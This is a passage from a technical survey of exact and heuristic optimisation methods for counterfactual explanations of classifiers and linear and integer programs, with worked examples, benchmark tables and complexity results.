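The constraints compare the distance to p_i only with the distances to prototypes of other classes. Another prototype of the target class may be closer than p_i, but the predicted label is then the same. Every program is feasible if ε is small enough, because p_i itself satisfies the constraints.

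To see what kind of constraint this is, leave out ε and expand both distances:

x'ᵀΩx' − 2p_iᵀΩx' + p_iᵀΩp_i ≤ x'ᵀΩx' − 2p_jᵀΩx' + p_jᵀΩp_j.

The quadratic term x'ᵀΩx' appears on both sides and cancels. Collecting the rest and halving it gives

(p_j − p_i)ᵀΩx' + ½(p_iᵀΩp_i − p_jᵀΩp_j) ≤ 0,

which is linear in x'. Each piece is therefore a polyhedron, a convex region with flat faces, and each program is an LP or a QP, as for linear models.

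In this example, a GLVQ model has target prototypes at (4, 0) and (0, 3) and a rival prototype at (0, 0), and the original input is (1, 0). For the prototype (4, 0), the constraint is −4x₁ + 8 ≤ 0, or x₁ ≥ 2. For (0, 3), it is −3x₂ + 4.5 ≤ 0, or x₂ ≥ 1.5. The first program returns (2, 0), at a distance of 1, and the second returns (1, 1.5), at a distance of 1.5, so the closest counterfactual is (2, 0).

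The union of the two half-planes is not convex, because it contains (2, 0) and (0, 1.5) but not their midpoint (1, 0.75). A local search that starts from the prototype (0, 3) can stop at (1, 1.5), which is better than all its neighbours but 50 per cent further away than necessary.

The formula's first term is misprinted with an extra factor of ½ in Artelt and Hammer's 2019 survey and in the 2020 conference version of their prototype paper. In the example, this error would move the boundaries to x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3 and triple the length of the change. It can also make the answer invalid. With a target prototype at 1 and a rival at 3 on a line, the boundary would move from 2 to 4, so the rival itself would satisfy the constraint.

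The same procedure can explain why a model declined to classify an input. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, consider models that give no answer when their certainty is too low, and look for the smallest change that would produce one. One measure of certainty compares the distance d₊ to the nearest prototype with the distance d₋ to the nearest prototype of any other class, and requires

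(d₋ − d₊)/(d₋ + d₊) ≥ t, or equivalently (1 + t)·d₊ − (1 − t)·d₋ ≤ 0.

Here the quadratic terms leave 2t·x'ᵀΩx' instead of cancelling, and this term is convex. In the example, requiring a certainty of 0.5 shrinks the half-plane x₁ ≥ 2 to a disc of radius 3.46 around (6, 0). If the certainty comes from estimated class probabilities, the constraint is no longer convex, but the paper gives a convex approximation whose answers are always valid, though they may not be the closest.

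### The LVQ benchmark

Artelt and Hammer measured the speed-up of 1.5 to 158 times mentioned in the first section on breast cancer diagnoses, handwritten digits and house prices. They used three prototypes per class and 4-fold cross-validation, and reduced the cancer data to five dimensions and the digits to ten. For the houses, they split the prices into two classes at $160,000 and let the search change only four of the nine features.

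The two general-purpose searches are Downhill-Simplex, which moves a small cluster of trial points towards better values, and CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly samples candidates and shifts its sampling towards the best ones. The table gives the mean Manhattan distance between each counterfactual and its original input.

| Model | Data set | One program per prototype | Downhill-Simplex | CMA-ES |
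|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | Breast cancer | 1.96 | 3.26 | 3.28 |
| GLVQ | Digits | 3.99 | 6.51 | 6.53 |
| GLVQ | House prices | 3.32 | 3.81 | 3.85 |
| GMLVQ | Breast cancer | 2.46 | 2.71 | 6.49 |
| GMLVQ | Digits | 4.40 | 21.34 | 11.63 |
| GMLVQ | House prices | 3.78 | 5.06 | 8.63 |
| Local-metric LVQ | Breast cancer | 1.57 | 2.00 | 1.61 |
| Local-metric LVQ | Digits | 7.53 | 8.12 | 7.88 |
| Local-metric LVQ | House prices | 8.20 | 12.74 | 12.59 |

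The programs are exact for GLVQ and GMLVQ, so the table shows how much further away the searches' counterfactuals were than the closest possible ones. On the breast cancer data with GLVQ, they were about two-thirds further away.

The searches may not be the only cause of these results. With GLVQ, two very different algorithms reached almost the same distance on every data set, which suggests that both minimised their shared objective and that the objective was the problem. It was a penalised form whose loss was the distance to the nearest target prototype, so minimising it moved the counterfactual past the boundary towards the prototype. In the example above, minimising (x₁ − 4)² + C·|x₁ − 1| with C = 1 gives x₁ = 3.5, a change of 2.5 when a change of 1 would be enough. With GMLVQ, the distances from the two searches differ widely, so at least one search also failed to minimise its objective.

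In local-metric LVQ each prototype or class has its own matrix, so the quadratic terms do not cancel and the constraints may not be convex. Artelt and Hammer used a heuristic for these models, explained in the next section, so even their method's distances in those rows may not be the shortest possible. The searches often found no counterfactual for these models, so their mean distances presumably cover only the cases where they found one.

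### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, each of which usually compares one feature with a threshold. The input ends up at a leaf, which carries a class label. Every test on the way to a leaf sets a lower or upper limit on one feature, so the inputs that reach the leaf form a box:

l_j ≤ x'_j ≤ u_j for every feature j,

where some limits may be infinite. The target region is the union of the boxes of all leaves with the target label.

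Finding the closest point in a box doesn't require a solver. The distance is a sum with one term per feature, and each limit involves only one feature, so we can find the best value for each feature separately. This is the allowed value nearest to x_j, which is l_j if x_j is too low, u_j if x_j is too high, and x_j itself otherwise. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada point out that this is the median of x_j, l_j and u_j. Clipping every feature this way in each leaf and choosing the closest of the resulting points gives the exact answer.

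Suppose a bank replaces its linear model with a tree that has two accepting leaves. The first accepts applicants with an income of at least 45, and the second accepts those with an income from 43 up to 45 and a debt of at most 7. For the applicant with income 40 and debt 10, clipping gives (45, 10) in the first leaf and (43, 7) in the second. The closest counterfactual is in the first leaf under Manhattan distance (5 versus 6) but in the second under Euclidean distance (4.24 versus 5).

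This example contradicts a corollary in Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's paper, according to which the two distances always lead to the same counterfactual in such a tree. The two distances do lead to the same point within a leaf, because clipping gives the closest point for any distance that sums a convex penalty on the change in each feature. But the best leaf can depend on the distance as well as on the feature weights.

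The answers for the other leaves are also useful because, sorted by distance, they form a list of different options of the kind Wachter and colleagues wanted to offer. The applicant could learn that she needs either 5 more in income, or 3 more in income and 3 less in debt.

In a regression tree, each leaf predicts a fixed number, so there may be no input that produces exactly the requested value. Artelt and Hammer suggest accepting any prediction within an interval instead.

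Searching leaf by leaf is no longer exact when the counterfactual must withstand errors. If each feature may end up to 1.5 away from its target in either direction, the second leaf is too narrow, because it is only 2 wide in income. The closest point that stays within a single leaf under all these errors is (46.5, 10), at a Euclidean distance of 6.5. But (44.5, 5.5) is closer, at 6.36, and is also safe, because every allowed error keeps it in one of the two accepting leaves. When Maragno and colleagues compared the one-leaf shortcut with their exact method, the shortcut was faster but gave more distant counterfactuals, and the gap widened as the allowed errors grew.

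#### Trees with weighted tests

In an oblique tree, each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. The leaves are then polyhedra instead of boxes, and each requires solving an LP or a QP. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tested both kinds of tree on six data sets, with 20 inputs from each class. The average time per counterfactual was at most 0.14 seconds for ordinary trees and 0.81 seconds for oblique ones. For 784-pixel images of digits, an oblique tree took 0.04 seconds under the Euclidean distance and about 0.6 seconds under the Manhattan distance.

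For the oblique trees, they also tried choosing the nearest existing case of the target class from the training and test data. The advantage is that every answer is a real case, but the answers were much further away. Their mean distance on the digits was 53.5, against 0.63 for the exact method. When the researchers fixed 47 per cent of the pixels, no existing case qualified, while the exact method always found an answer.

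For ordinary trees, the baseline was Feature Tweaking, which Tolomei and colleagues had described as optimal for a single tree. On the breast cancer data, its mean distance was 0.36, compared with 0.13 for the exact method, so it is not optimal.

*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) uses a tree to classify whole optimisation problems rather than people or objects. Each node tests whether a stored candidate solution satisfies the problem's constraints or, in one variant, a single constraint. The method then solves one program for every leaf labelled feasible.

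### Nearest neighbours under the Euclidean distance

A k-nearest-neighbour model stores labelled cases and gives a new input the majority label of the k closest cases, with k usually odd. When k = 1, this is a prototype model in which every stored case is a prototype, so solving one program for each stored case of the target class is enough.

For larger k, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, find the convex pieces by imagining a ball that grows around x'. Call the stored cases accepted and rejected, and let ties count in favour of acceptance. The model accepts x' if (k + 1)/2 accepted cases enter the ball no later than (k + 1)/2 rejected ones do. This happens exactly when there are

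- a set A of (k + 1)/2 accepted cases, and
- a set B of at most (k − 1)/2 rejected cases, which may be closer than those in A,

such that every case in A is at least as close to x' as every rejected case outside B.

Once A and B are fixed, the condition is a list of comparisons between two distances. Under the Euclidean distance, each comparison is a linear inequality because the quadratic terms cancel, as they did for prototypes. Each pair of sets therefore defines a polyhedron, and the accepted region is the union of these polyhedra. Finding the closest point in each polyhedron is a QP that can be solved in polynomial time.

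With n stored cases, there are at most n^(2k) polyhedra, so for any fixed k the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time, n^O(k). If the change from x to x' is measured by Manhattan distance but the model still finds neighbours by Euclidean distance, the polyhedra stay the same and each program becomes an LP.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still take far too long. The search can be limited to sets B of the largest allowed size, because a larger B removes constraints, but this leaves the following numbers of programs to solve.

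| k | 100 stored cases per class | 1,000 stored cases per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 495,000 | 500 million |
| 5 | 800 million | 83 trillion |

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this growth. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete when k is part of the input. They also show, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that k must affect the exponent of n, not just a constant factor.

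The proof turns the search for a clique, a group of k nodes in a network that are all linked to one another, into a search for a counterfactual. Each node becomes an accepted case, all of them equally far from the original input, with linked nodes closer together than unlinked ones. There are also k rejected cases, one identical to the original input and the others extremely close to it. With 2k − 1 neighbours, the model accepts a point only if k accepted cases are at least as close to it as the farthest rejected case. The shortest move that achieves this is shorter if those k accepted cases are all close together, which means that their nodes form a clique. An algorithm that finds the closest counterfactual would therefore also determine whether the network contains a clique of k nodes.

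*Nearest Neighbors Counterfactuals* (Magagnini and De Leone, 2025) also uses optimisation to compute counterfactuals for these models. Barceló and colleagues describe its algorithm as very similar to their own, but without the theoretical analysis.

### Manhattan distance and binary features

If the model finds its neighbours by Manhattan distance, the pieces are no longer convex. For example, with one accepted case at (8, 4) and one rejected case at (0, 0), the points (7, −4) and (3, 4) are both closer to the accepted case, but their midpoint (5, 0) is closer to the rejected one.

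Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the closest counterfactual is NP-complete for every odd k if the change is also measured by Manhattan distance. For k = 1, this holds even when the model stores only one case of each class. The proof uses the knapsack problem of choosing items worth at least half the total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each item becomes a feature. The original input is 0 in every feature, the accepted case has the item's weight w_i, and the rejected case has slightly less, with a gap proportional to the item's value v_i. Raising a feature from 0 reduces the distance to both cases equally until it reaches the rejected case's value. Raising it further, to w_i, moves the input towards the accepted case and away from the rejected one by an amount proportional to v_i. Finding a counterfactual within a given distance therefore means choosing which features to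 raise in full, which is the knapsack problem.

Solving one program per piece would still give the right answer, but there are too many pieces. Comparing two stored cases divides each feature's range into three intervals: below both, between them and above both. The constraint is linear within each combination of intervals, so d features can give 3^d pieces, or about 3.5 billion for 20 features.

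The problem is also NP-complete for binary features, where the distance is the number of features that differ. For vectors of zeros and ones, this number equals the squared Euclidean distance, so the comparisons remain linear. The difficulty comes instead from requiring whole numbers, which makes the sets of allowed points non-convex, because a point halfway between two different binary inputs is not binary.

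Exact solvers can still handle many of these problems. In *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming*, Contardo, Fukasawa and colleagues (2023) formulate the problem for Manhattan distance as a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each stored case is among the k nearest. They shrink the program by discarding stored cases that are too far away to matter. Suppose a search has already found a counterfactual at distance D from x, with its k nearest stored cases all within a distance e of it. Any closer counterfactual is also within D of x, so it is at most 2D from the known one and has at least k stored cases within 2D + e of it. A stored case more than 3D + e from x therefore cannot be among its k nearest. The argument needs only the triangle inequality, so it also works for Euclidean distance,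 where halving the number of stored cases would cut the number of programs for k = 3 to about an eighth.

Contardo and colleagues also start with only some of the rejected cases, which makes the problem easier and cannot move the answer further from x. If the full model accepts that answer, it is optimal. Otherwise they add the rejected cases among its k nearest neighbours and solve again. They group the accepted cases and split the groups as needed. They tested these techniques on nine data sets with up to 4,000 stored cases, using values of k from 5 to 35 and a limit of one hour per problem, and report significantly shorter computing times.

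For binary features, Barceló and colleagues compared an integer quadratic program with a logical formula given to a satisfiability solver. The quadratic program scaled better, but its solver used eight processor threads while the satisfiability solver used one. In one example, changing 13 of 784 black-or-white pixels changed an image's classification from 4 to 9. Their experiments covered only k = 1. On a laptop, they could compute explanations for hundreds of features and about a thousand stored cases in under two minutes.

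## Quadratic boundaries and linear optimisation models

Solving one program per region fails when a region, such as the outside of a disc, cannot be divided into finitely many convex pieces. Classifiers with quadratic boundaries often produce such regions. Convex optimisation can still find their closest counterfactuals exactly in one special case, and it usually approximates them well in the others. A change of variables helps to explain the output of a linear program by turning a problem that looks non-convex into a convex one.

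### The quadratic class constraint

Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) models each class k as a normal distribution with its own mean μ_k and covariance matrix Σ_k. It assigns an input to the class with the highest score

s_k(x') = −½(x' − μ_k)ᵀΣ_k⁻¹(x' − μ_k) − ½ log det Σ_k + log π_k,

where π_k is the share of cases that belong to class k. Target class i beats a rival j when s_j(x') − s_i(x') < 0. Expanding the squares gives

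½x'ᵀ(Σ_i⁻¹ − Σ_j⁻¹)x' + (Σ_j⁻¹μ_j − Σ_i⁻¹μ_i)·x' + c < 0,

where c collects the terms without x'. Unlike in linear discriminant analysis, the quadratic terms do not cancel.

Gaussian naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, so the covariance matrices are diagonal. The matrix of the constraint is then diagonal too, with an entry 1/σ_i² − 1/σ_j² for each feature, where σ_i² and σ_j² are the feature's variances in the two classes.

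For local-metric LVQ, requiring x' to be closer to the target prototype p_i than to a rival p_j gives

½x'ᵀ(Ω_i − Ω_j)x' + (Ω_jp_j − Ω_ip_i)·x' + ½(p_iᵀΩ_ip_i − p_jᵀΩ_jp_j) < 0.

Artelt and Hammer print the linear term with the same extra factor of ½ as in their formula for a shared metric.

All three constraints have a matrix of the form A_i − A_j, where A_i comes from the target and A_j from the rival. Both matrices are positive semidefinite, because inverse covariance matrices and distance metrics always are, but their difference may not be. The constraint is convex only if the difference is positive semidefinite, which for QDA means that the target class varies no more than the rival in any direction. In naive Bayes, a single feature that varies more in the target class makes the constraint non-convex.

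In a two-class model, the target class's region is non-convex, whatever formula describes it, if vᵀ(A_i − A_j)v < 0 for some direction v. Far enough from the original input along either v or −v, the quadratic term outweighs the linear and constant terms, and the model assigns the target class. A convex region containing two such points at equal distances would also contain their midpoint, but that is the original input, which lies outside the target class.

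A one-dimensional example shows both cases. Two equally common classes have mean 0, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 4. The scores are −x'²/2 for the narrow class and −x'²/8 − log 2 for the wide one, so the wide class wins where

log 2 − (3/8)x'² < 0, that is, where |x'| > 1.36.

This region consists of two separate rays. The classifier predicts the narrow class on the interval between them, which is convex, so convexity again depends on the target class.

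With one feature, we could solve one program per ray, but with more features the wide class can occupy the outside of an ellipse, where that approach fails.

### The convex-concave procedure

For the general case, Artelt and Hammer use a heuristic that replaces the non-convex constraint with a series of convex ones. This is also the heuristic behind the local-metric results in the LVQ benchmark. It works as follows:

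1. Write the constraint as f(x') − g(x') ≤ 0, where g(x') = ½x'ᵀA_jx' and f contains all the other terms. Both functions are convex.
2. Choose a starting point x_0 in the target class.
3. Replace g with its tangent at the current point x_k, which is ĝ(x') = g(x_k) + (A_jx_k)·(x' − x_k).
4. Minimise θ(x', x) subject to f(x') − ĝ(x') ≤ 0. This is a convex program, and its solution becomes x_{k+1}.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the point stops moving.

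With several rivals, step 3 applies to each constraint separately and step 4 includes them all.

A convex function never falls below its tangent, so ĝ ≤ g. Every point that satisfies the convex constraint therefore satisfies the original one, so each new point is a valid counterfactual. The tangent touches g at the current point, so that point also satisfies the new constraint and the distance never increases. If the search starts from a training case that the model assigns to the target class, the answer is at least as close as that case.

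The answer may still be far from the closest one. In the example, let the original input be 0.5 and the target the wide class, so that f(x') = x'²/8 + log 2 and g(x') = x'²/2. If the search starts at −3, the first convex constraint is

x'²/8 + log 2 + 3x' + 4.5 ≤ 0,

which allows values from −22.12 to −1.88. The closest of these to 0.5 is −1.88. The next steps give −1.45 and −1.363, and the procedure settles at −1.36, a distance of 1.86. The other boundary point, +1.36, is only 0.86 away, but the procedure cannot cross the gap between the two rays. A start at +3 would have found it.

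Artelt and Hammer also suggest starting from the original input, which is outside the target class. At 0.5 the convex constraint has no solution, so starting there requires the penalty version of the procedure, which allows a violation s ≥ 0, adds τ·s to the objective, and increases the weight τ at each step. From 0.5 the procedure moves to the right and reaches +1.36. From an original input of 0 it never moves, because the tangent to g is flat there and any step away from 0 increases both the distance and the estimated violation. It is therefore worth trying several starting points and checking the final answer with the model.

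### An exact answer for a single quadratic constraint

A two-class QDA or naive Bayes model has only one class constraint. If the distance is squared Euclidean, a semidefinite program gives the exact minimum even when the constraint is not convex. The same holds for local-metric LVQ if there is only one rival prototype.

Write the constraint as x'ᵀAx' + b·x' + r ≤ 0. The derivation introduces a matrix X to stand for x'x'ᵀ, the table of all products of two features. Since x'ᵀAx' equals trace(Ax'x'ᵀ), the objective and the constraint both become linear in X and x':

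minimise trace(X) − 2x·x' + x·x
subject to trace(AX) + b·x' + r ≤ 0.

The condition X = x'x'ᵀ is not convex, so the program requires only that X − x'x'ᵀ be positive semidefinite. This holds exactly when the larger matrix with rows (X, x') and (x'ᵀ, 1) is positive semidefinite, and that matrix is linear in X and x'.

Loosening a condition cannot raise the minimum, so the program gives a lower bound on the squared distance. With a single quadratic constraint, the bound equals the true minimum if some point satisfies the constraint strictly. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove this through duality, and the result holds for any quadratic objective.

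In the example, X is a single number, and the program is to minimise X − x' + 0.25 subject to X ≥ (8/3)·log 2 = 1.848 and X ≥ x'². For a given X, the best x' is √X. The objective becomes X − √X + 0.25, which grows with X over the allowed range, so the optimum is X = 1.848 and x' = 1.36. Its value is 0.739, the squared distance from 0.5 to 1.36. The program needs no starting point and cannot return a point on the wrong ray.

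Artelt and Hammer say X can be discarded after solving, but this is unsafe when several counterfactuals tie for closest. If the original input is 0, the objective is X, and every x' between −1.36 and 1.36 is optimal. A solver may well return x' = 0, which belongs to the wrong class. The minimum distance is still correct, and the two closest counterfactuals are ±√X, which are −1.36 and 1.36. With more features, shifting the original input very slightly usually breaks the tie.

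### When the semidefinite program stops being exact

The guarantee applies to problems with a quadratic objective and one quadratic constraint. Small departures from this form can make the answer useless, as in the example with original input 0.5.

| Problem | x' from the semidefinite program | Its minimum | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 1.36 | 0.739 | 0.739 |
| Squared distance, with the rule x' ≤ 1 | 1.00 | 1.098 | 3.458 |
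| Manhattan distance | 0.50 | 0 | 0.860 |

With the Manhattan distance, X no longer appears in the objective. X can therefore grow until the constraint holds, while x' stays at the original input, without increasing the objective. This happens for every non-convex quadratic constraint, so the program gives no information about the Manhattan distance.

Adding the single linear inequality x' ≤ 1 removes the nearer ray, so the closest counterfactual is now −1.36, but the semidefinite program returns 1, which belongs to the wrong class. In *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2020) write that limits on features and frozen features fit easily into their programs without changing the computational complexity. That is correct for convex programs. For a quadratic model with an exact semidefinite program, freezing a feature preserves the guarantee of exactness, because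 we can substitute the feature's value and still have one quadratic constraint, but adding an upper or lower limit can remove that guarantee.

Additional classes have a similar effect because each rival class adds a quadratic constraint. The semidefinite program then gives only a lower bound on the squared Euclidean distance. The bound still helps to judge an answer from the convex-concave procedure, which accepts extra convex rules and either distance. With the rule x' ≤ 1, the bound is 1.098, so no counterfactual is closer than √1.098 ≈ 1.05. The procedure's answer, at a distance of 1.86, is therefore at most 77 per cent farther away than the closest counterfactual, and in this case it is optimal.

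### Explaining the output of a linear program

People also want explanations for decisions that come from an optimisation model instead of a classifier. The World Food Programme, for example, uses a linear program to choose the cheapest basket of foods that meets nutritional requirements. A supplier whose lentils are not in the basket might ask how far their price would have to fall for them to be included.

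Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations for linear optimization*, study such questions for the linear program

minimise c·z subject to Az ≥ b and z ≥ 0.

In the food example, z lists the amounts to buy, c the prices, A the nutrients in each food and b the requirements. The original input is now the set of parameters (c, A, b), and a counterfactual is a changed set that leads to a decision z in a favoured set D, such as the baskets with at least 5 units of lentils. The paper defines three kinds:

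- A relative counterfactual makes some decision in D feasible at a cost of at most α times the original optimal cost, where the user chooses α.
- A weak counterfactual makes some decision in D optimal.
- A strong counterfactual makes every optimal decision lie in D.

Suppose wheat costs 2 per unit and lentils cost 3, each unit supplies one unit of the only nutrient, and the basket needs 10. The cheapest basket is 10 units of wheat, which costs 20. If only the lentil price can change and α = 1.1, a basket with 5 units of each food may cost at most 22, so the relative counterfactual is a lentil price of 2.40. The all-wheat basket is still cheaper at that price, so the lentil supplier would sell nothing unless the buyer agreed to pay the extra 2. The weak counterfactual is a price of 2.00, at which all mixtures of the two foods cost the same and the solver may pick any of them. A strong counterfactual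 needs a price below 2.00, but there is no closest one, because any such price can be raised slightly and still be below 2.00.

### A change of variables for relative counterfactuals

Finding a relative counterfactual means choosing the parameters and the decision together, so the constraints contain products such as price times quantity. These products, called bilinear terms, make the problem non-convex. For example, a budget of 10 covers 1 unit at a price of 10 or 10 units at a price of 1, but not the midpoint, 5.5 units at a price of 5.5, which costs 30.25.

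Kurtz and colleagues remove the products by giving them names:

w_j = c_jz_j and u_ij = a_ijz_j.

In the food example, w_j is the money spent on food j, and u_ij is the amount of nutrient i that it supplies. The limits on cost and nutrients become

w_1 + … + w_n ≤ α·(original cost) and u_i1 + … + u_in ≥ b_i for every nutrient i,

which are linear. If the price of food j must stay between l_j and h_j, multiplying by z_j ≥ 0 gives l_jz_j ≤ w_j ≤ h_jz_j, which is linear too. After solving, c_j = w_j/z_j recovers the price. If z_j is 0, the food can keep its old price.

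The method requires that the sets of allowed parameters and favoured decisions be convex and bounded, and that decisions be non-negative. The limits on one food's price and nutrients must also be independent of those on other foods. A supplier's fixed budget for price cuts across several foods would violate this condition, because the budget constraint would contain a sum of ratios w_j/z_j. Without such assumptions, the problem is strongly NP-hard, even if only the constraints can change.

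The distance needs care for the same reason, since the price change w_j/z_j − ĉ_j, where ĉ_j is the old price, contains a ratio. One solution is to weight the change by the amount bought:

z_j·|c_j − ĉ_j| = |w_j − ĉ_jz_j|.

This is convex, and the whole problem becomes an LP. In the lentil example, the LP returns 5 units of each food and w = 12 for lentils, so the price is 12/5 = 2.40, as before. The weighting changes which counterfactual counts as closest, because a large price change on a food bought in small amounts adds little to the distance. If only one food's parameters can change, the unweighted distance also works. The search then fixes a maximum change, solves a convex program to check whether it is enough, and uses bisection to narrow down the smallest sufficient value.

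Kurtz and colleagues tested the LP on NETLIB, a standard collection of linear programs. They required changes of at least 5 per cent in three randomly chosen decision variables, with α = 1, and let some parameters in one, five or ten columns of the problem change by up to 100 per cent. The table gives average times in seconds for ten columns.

| Size of the linear program | Original problem | Relative counterfactual, LP | Relative counterfactual, bilinear |
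|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 534 variables and 351 constraints | 0.13 | 0.17 | 43.97 |
| Up to 2,167 variables and 906 constraints | 0.50 | 0.51 | 32.76 |
| Up to 22,275 variables and 16,675 constraints | 17.35 | 4.95 | 202.81 |

The LP never reached the 30-minute time limit, while the bilinear form reached it in up to 6 per cent of cases. The two forms minimise different distances, weighted and unweighted, so part of the gap may come from the objective. The average times for counterfactuals leave out questions with no solution, which were 35 to 42 per cent of the total in these three groups. This helps to explain how a counterfactual could take less time than the original problem.

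### Weak and strong counterfactuals

A weak counterfactual also needs a proof that the favoured decision is optimal. By the duality theory of linear programming, z is optimal exactly when some y ≥ 0 satisfies

Aᵀy ≤ c and c·z ≤ b·y,

in addition to the original constraints on z. Each coefficient a_ij now appears in a product with z_j and in another with y_i, so the change of variables no longer removes all the products. Kurtz and colleagues prove that finding the closest weak or strong counterfactual is strongly NP-hard.

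The closest counterfactual may not exist. Suppose the problem is to minimise z subject to a·z = a and z ≥ 0, where a is initially 0. The optimum is then z = 0, but for any a > 0 it is z = 1. If the favoured decisions are those with z ≥ 1, any increase in a, however small, produces one, so there is no smallest change.

In a case study with food data from Syria, the researchers asked what price changes would remove milk and wheat from the cheapest basket. They set α = 1 and allowed changes of up to 50 per cent. "Blend" in the table is a wheat-soy blend that was already in the basket.

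| Kind | Price changes | Time, prices only | Time, prices and nutrients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | blend −22.4% | 0.2 s | 1.1 s |
| Weak | wheat +19.3%, blend −18.3% | 2.8 s | stopped at 600 s |
| Strong | wheat +19.6%, blend −18.3% | 566 s | stopped at 600 s |

The relative counterfactual makes a basket without milk and wheat as cheap as the original basket was. But the original basket also contains the blend, so its cost falls too, and the optimiser does not switch. A supplier who wants to know what would change the actual decision therefore needs a weak or strong counterfactual, which is slower to compute. Some of those calculations were numerically unstable. Changing the solver's accuracy settings could produce a very different answer, and sometimes the researchers could not confirm that an answer was valid.

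### Whole-number decisions

Many optimisation models include yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a clinic in a district. For these models, *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that just deciding whether a weak or strong counterfactual exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if only one constraint can change. This class is one level above NP and widely believed to be harder. A proposed solution to an NP problem is easy to check, but here even checking a proposed change requires solving integer programs to show that no other decision beats the favoured one.

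The proof uses a knapsack game in which a leader removes up to k items and wins if a follower then cannot pack items worth K or more in total. Raising an item's weight above the knapsack's capacity has the same effect as removing it, so the leader can win exactly when some allowed change of weights brings the value of the best packing below K. Deciding whether the leader can win is known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

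Engelhardt and colleagues also give exact algorithms for problems with one changeable constraint. When the objective stays fixed, the algorithm takes each possible total cost v and looks for the smallest change that makes a favoured decision of cost v feasible and every cheaper decision infeasible. There are too many cheaper decisions to list, so it starts without excluding any, solves the problem, finds a cheaper decision that is still feasible, adds a constraint to exclude it, and solves again.

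The algorithm was tested on 960 problems of choosing the cheapest items that reach a required total weight, with 10 to 40 items and weights that could change by up to 5 per cent. It found an optimal counterfactual in 668 cases and established that none existed in 250. The other 42, all with 30 or 40 items, reached the ten-hour limit. Finding relative counterfactuals for linear programs with thousands of variables took seconds, so requiring both whole numbers and optimality makes the computation slow.

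*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* shows that the set of valid changes is a finite union of polyhedra, some of them without part of their boundary. In one of its examples, a planner must choose two of three items with costs 3, 1 and 2 and weights a₁, a₂ and 3. The chosen pair must weigh at least 10, and the planner wants the optimal pair to include the third item. This happens if a₂ ≥ 7, which makes the second and third items the cheapest feasible pair, or if a₁ ≥ 7 and a₁ + a₂ < 10, which makes the first and third the only feasible pair. Each condition describes a polyhedron, so solving one program per region would find the closest counterfactual, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

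The paper's decision tree approximates this union with far fewer regions. On 125 problems from the same knapsack collection, the tree had a median time of 21 seconds and a median distance of 37, compared with 989 seconds and 36 for the exact algorithm. The comparison slightly favours the tree, because only the tree could use fractional weights. The tree missed 13 counterfactuals that the exact algorithm found, and found 2 that the exact algorithm missed within its time limit.

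## Tree ensembles, neural networks and categorical features

Tree ensembles and many neural networks also divide the input space into convex pieces, and finding the closest point in one piece is as easy as before. But there are often far too many pieces to solve a separate program for each. Exact methods therefore add integer variables that let the solver choose the piece. This makes the problem a mixed-integer program (MIP), which is NP-hard in general, although solvers can handle many problems of practical size.

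### Too many pieces

A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees. In a random forest, the trees vote or average their class scores. Suppose the bank uses three trees and accepts an application if at least two of them do:

- Tree A accepts incomes of at least 45.
- Tree B accepts debts of at most 7.
- Tree C accepts incomes of at least 42 combined with debts of at most 9.

The applicant with income 40 and debt 10 gets no votes. Her closest counterfactual under the Manhattan distance is (42, 7), where B and C accept. The total change is 5, compared with 6 for (45, 9), where A and C accept.

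Every input falls in one leaf of each tree, so the forest's prediction is constant over the region where those leaves overlap. Each such region is a box, and clipping the original input to the box gives the closest point in it. But with 100 trees of 32 leaves each, there are 32¹⁰⁰ ways to choose one leaf per tree. Although most of these combinations have no overlap, the number of non-empty boxes can still grow exponentially with the size of the forest.

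A ReLU network consists of units that compute max(0, w·x + b), a weighted sum with negative values replaced by 0. A unit is active if its sum is positive. For a fixed pattern of active units, the network is linear, and the inputs that produce the pattern form a polyhedron. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ patterns, but fewer can occur when the model has few features. For a single layer of 200 units, the limit is about 20,000 patterns with two features and 57 trillion with eight.

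Categorical features, such as type of housing, cause a different problem because they have no intermediate values. Models usually represent such a feature with one yes-or-no variable per category, exactly one of which is 1, so the allowed points are isolated. With only a few such features, we can fix each combination of categories in turn and solve a convex program for the remaining features. Three features with four categories each would require 64 programs, but 30 yes-or-no features would require about a billion.

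### Choosing a piece with binary variables

A MIP describes all the pieces at once and uses binary variables, which must be 0 or 1, to select one of them. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, encode a ReLU unit by splitting its weighted sum into a positive part u, which is the unit's output, and a negative part v:

u − v = w·x' + b
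0 ≤ u ≤ H·z
0 ≤ v ≤ L·(1 − z)
z = 0 or z = 1.

If z = 1, then v must be 0 and the output is u = w·x' + b. If z = 0, the output is 0 and the weighted sum is −v, which is at most 0. The constants H and L bound how far the sum can rise above or fall below 0 within the allowed range of the features. All the constraints are linear except the requirement that z be 0 or 1. Units in later layers work the same way, with the previous layer's outputs u as their inputs.

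Each leaf of a tree gets a binary variable, and exactly one variable per tree must be 1. Choosing a leaf forces x' to stay within that leaf's limits. The ensemble's score is a weighted sum of the leaf variables, so the class constraint is linear.

Kanamori and colleagues also give every feature a finite list of possible changes, with one binary variable per change. The amount each change adds to the distance is known in advance, so the objective is linear for any distance that sums over the features. This suits categorical features, but for continuous ones the method can miss a better counterfactual that needs a change not on the list.

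### Branch and bound

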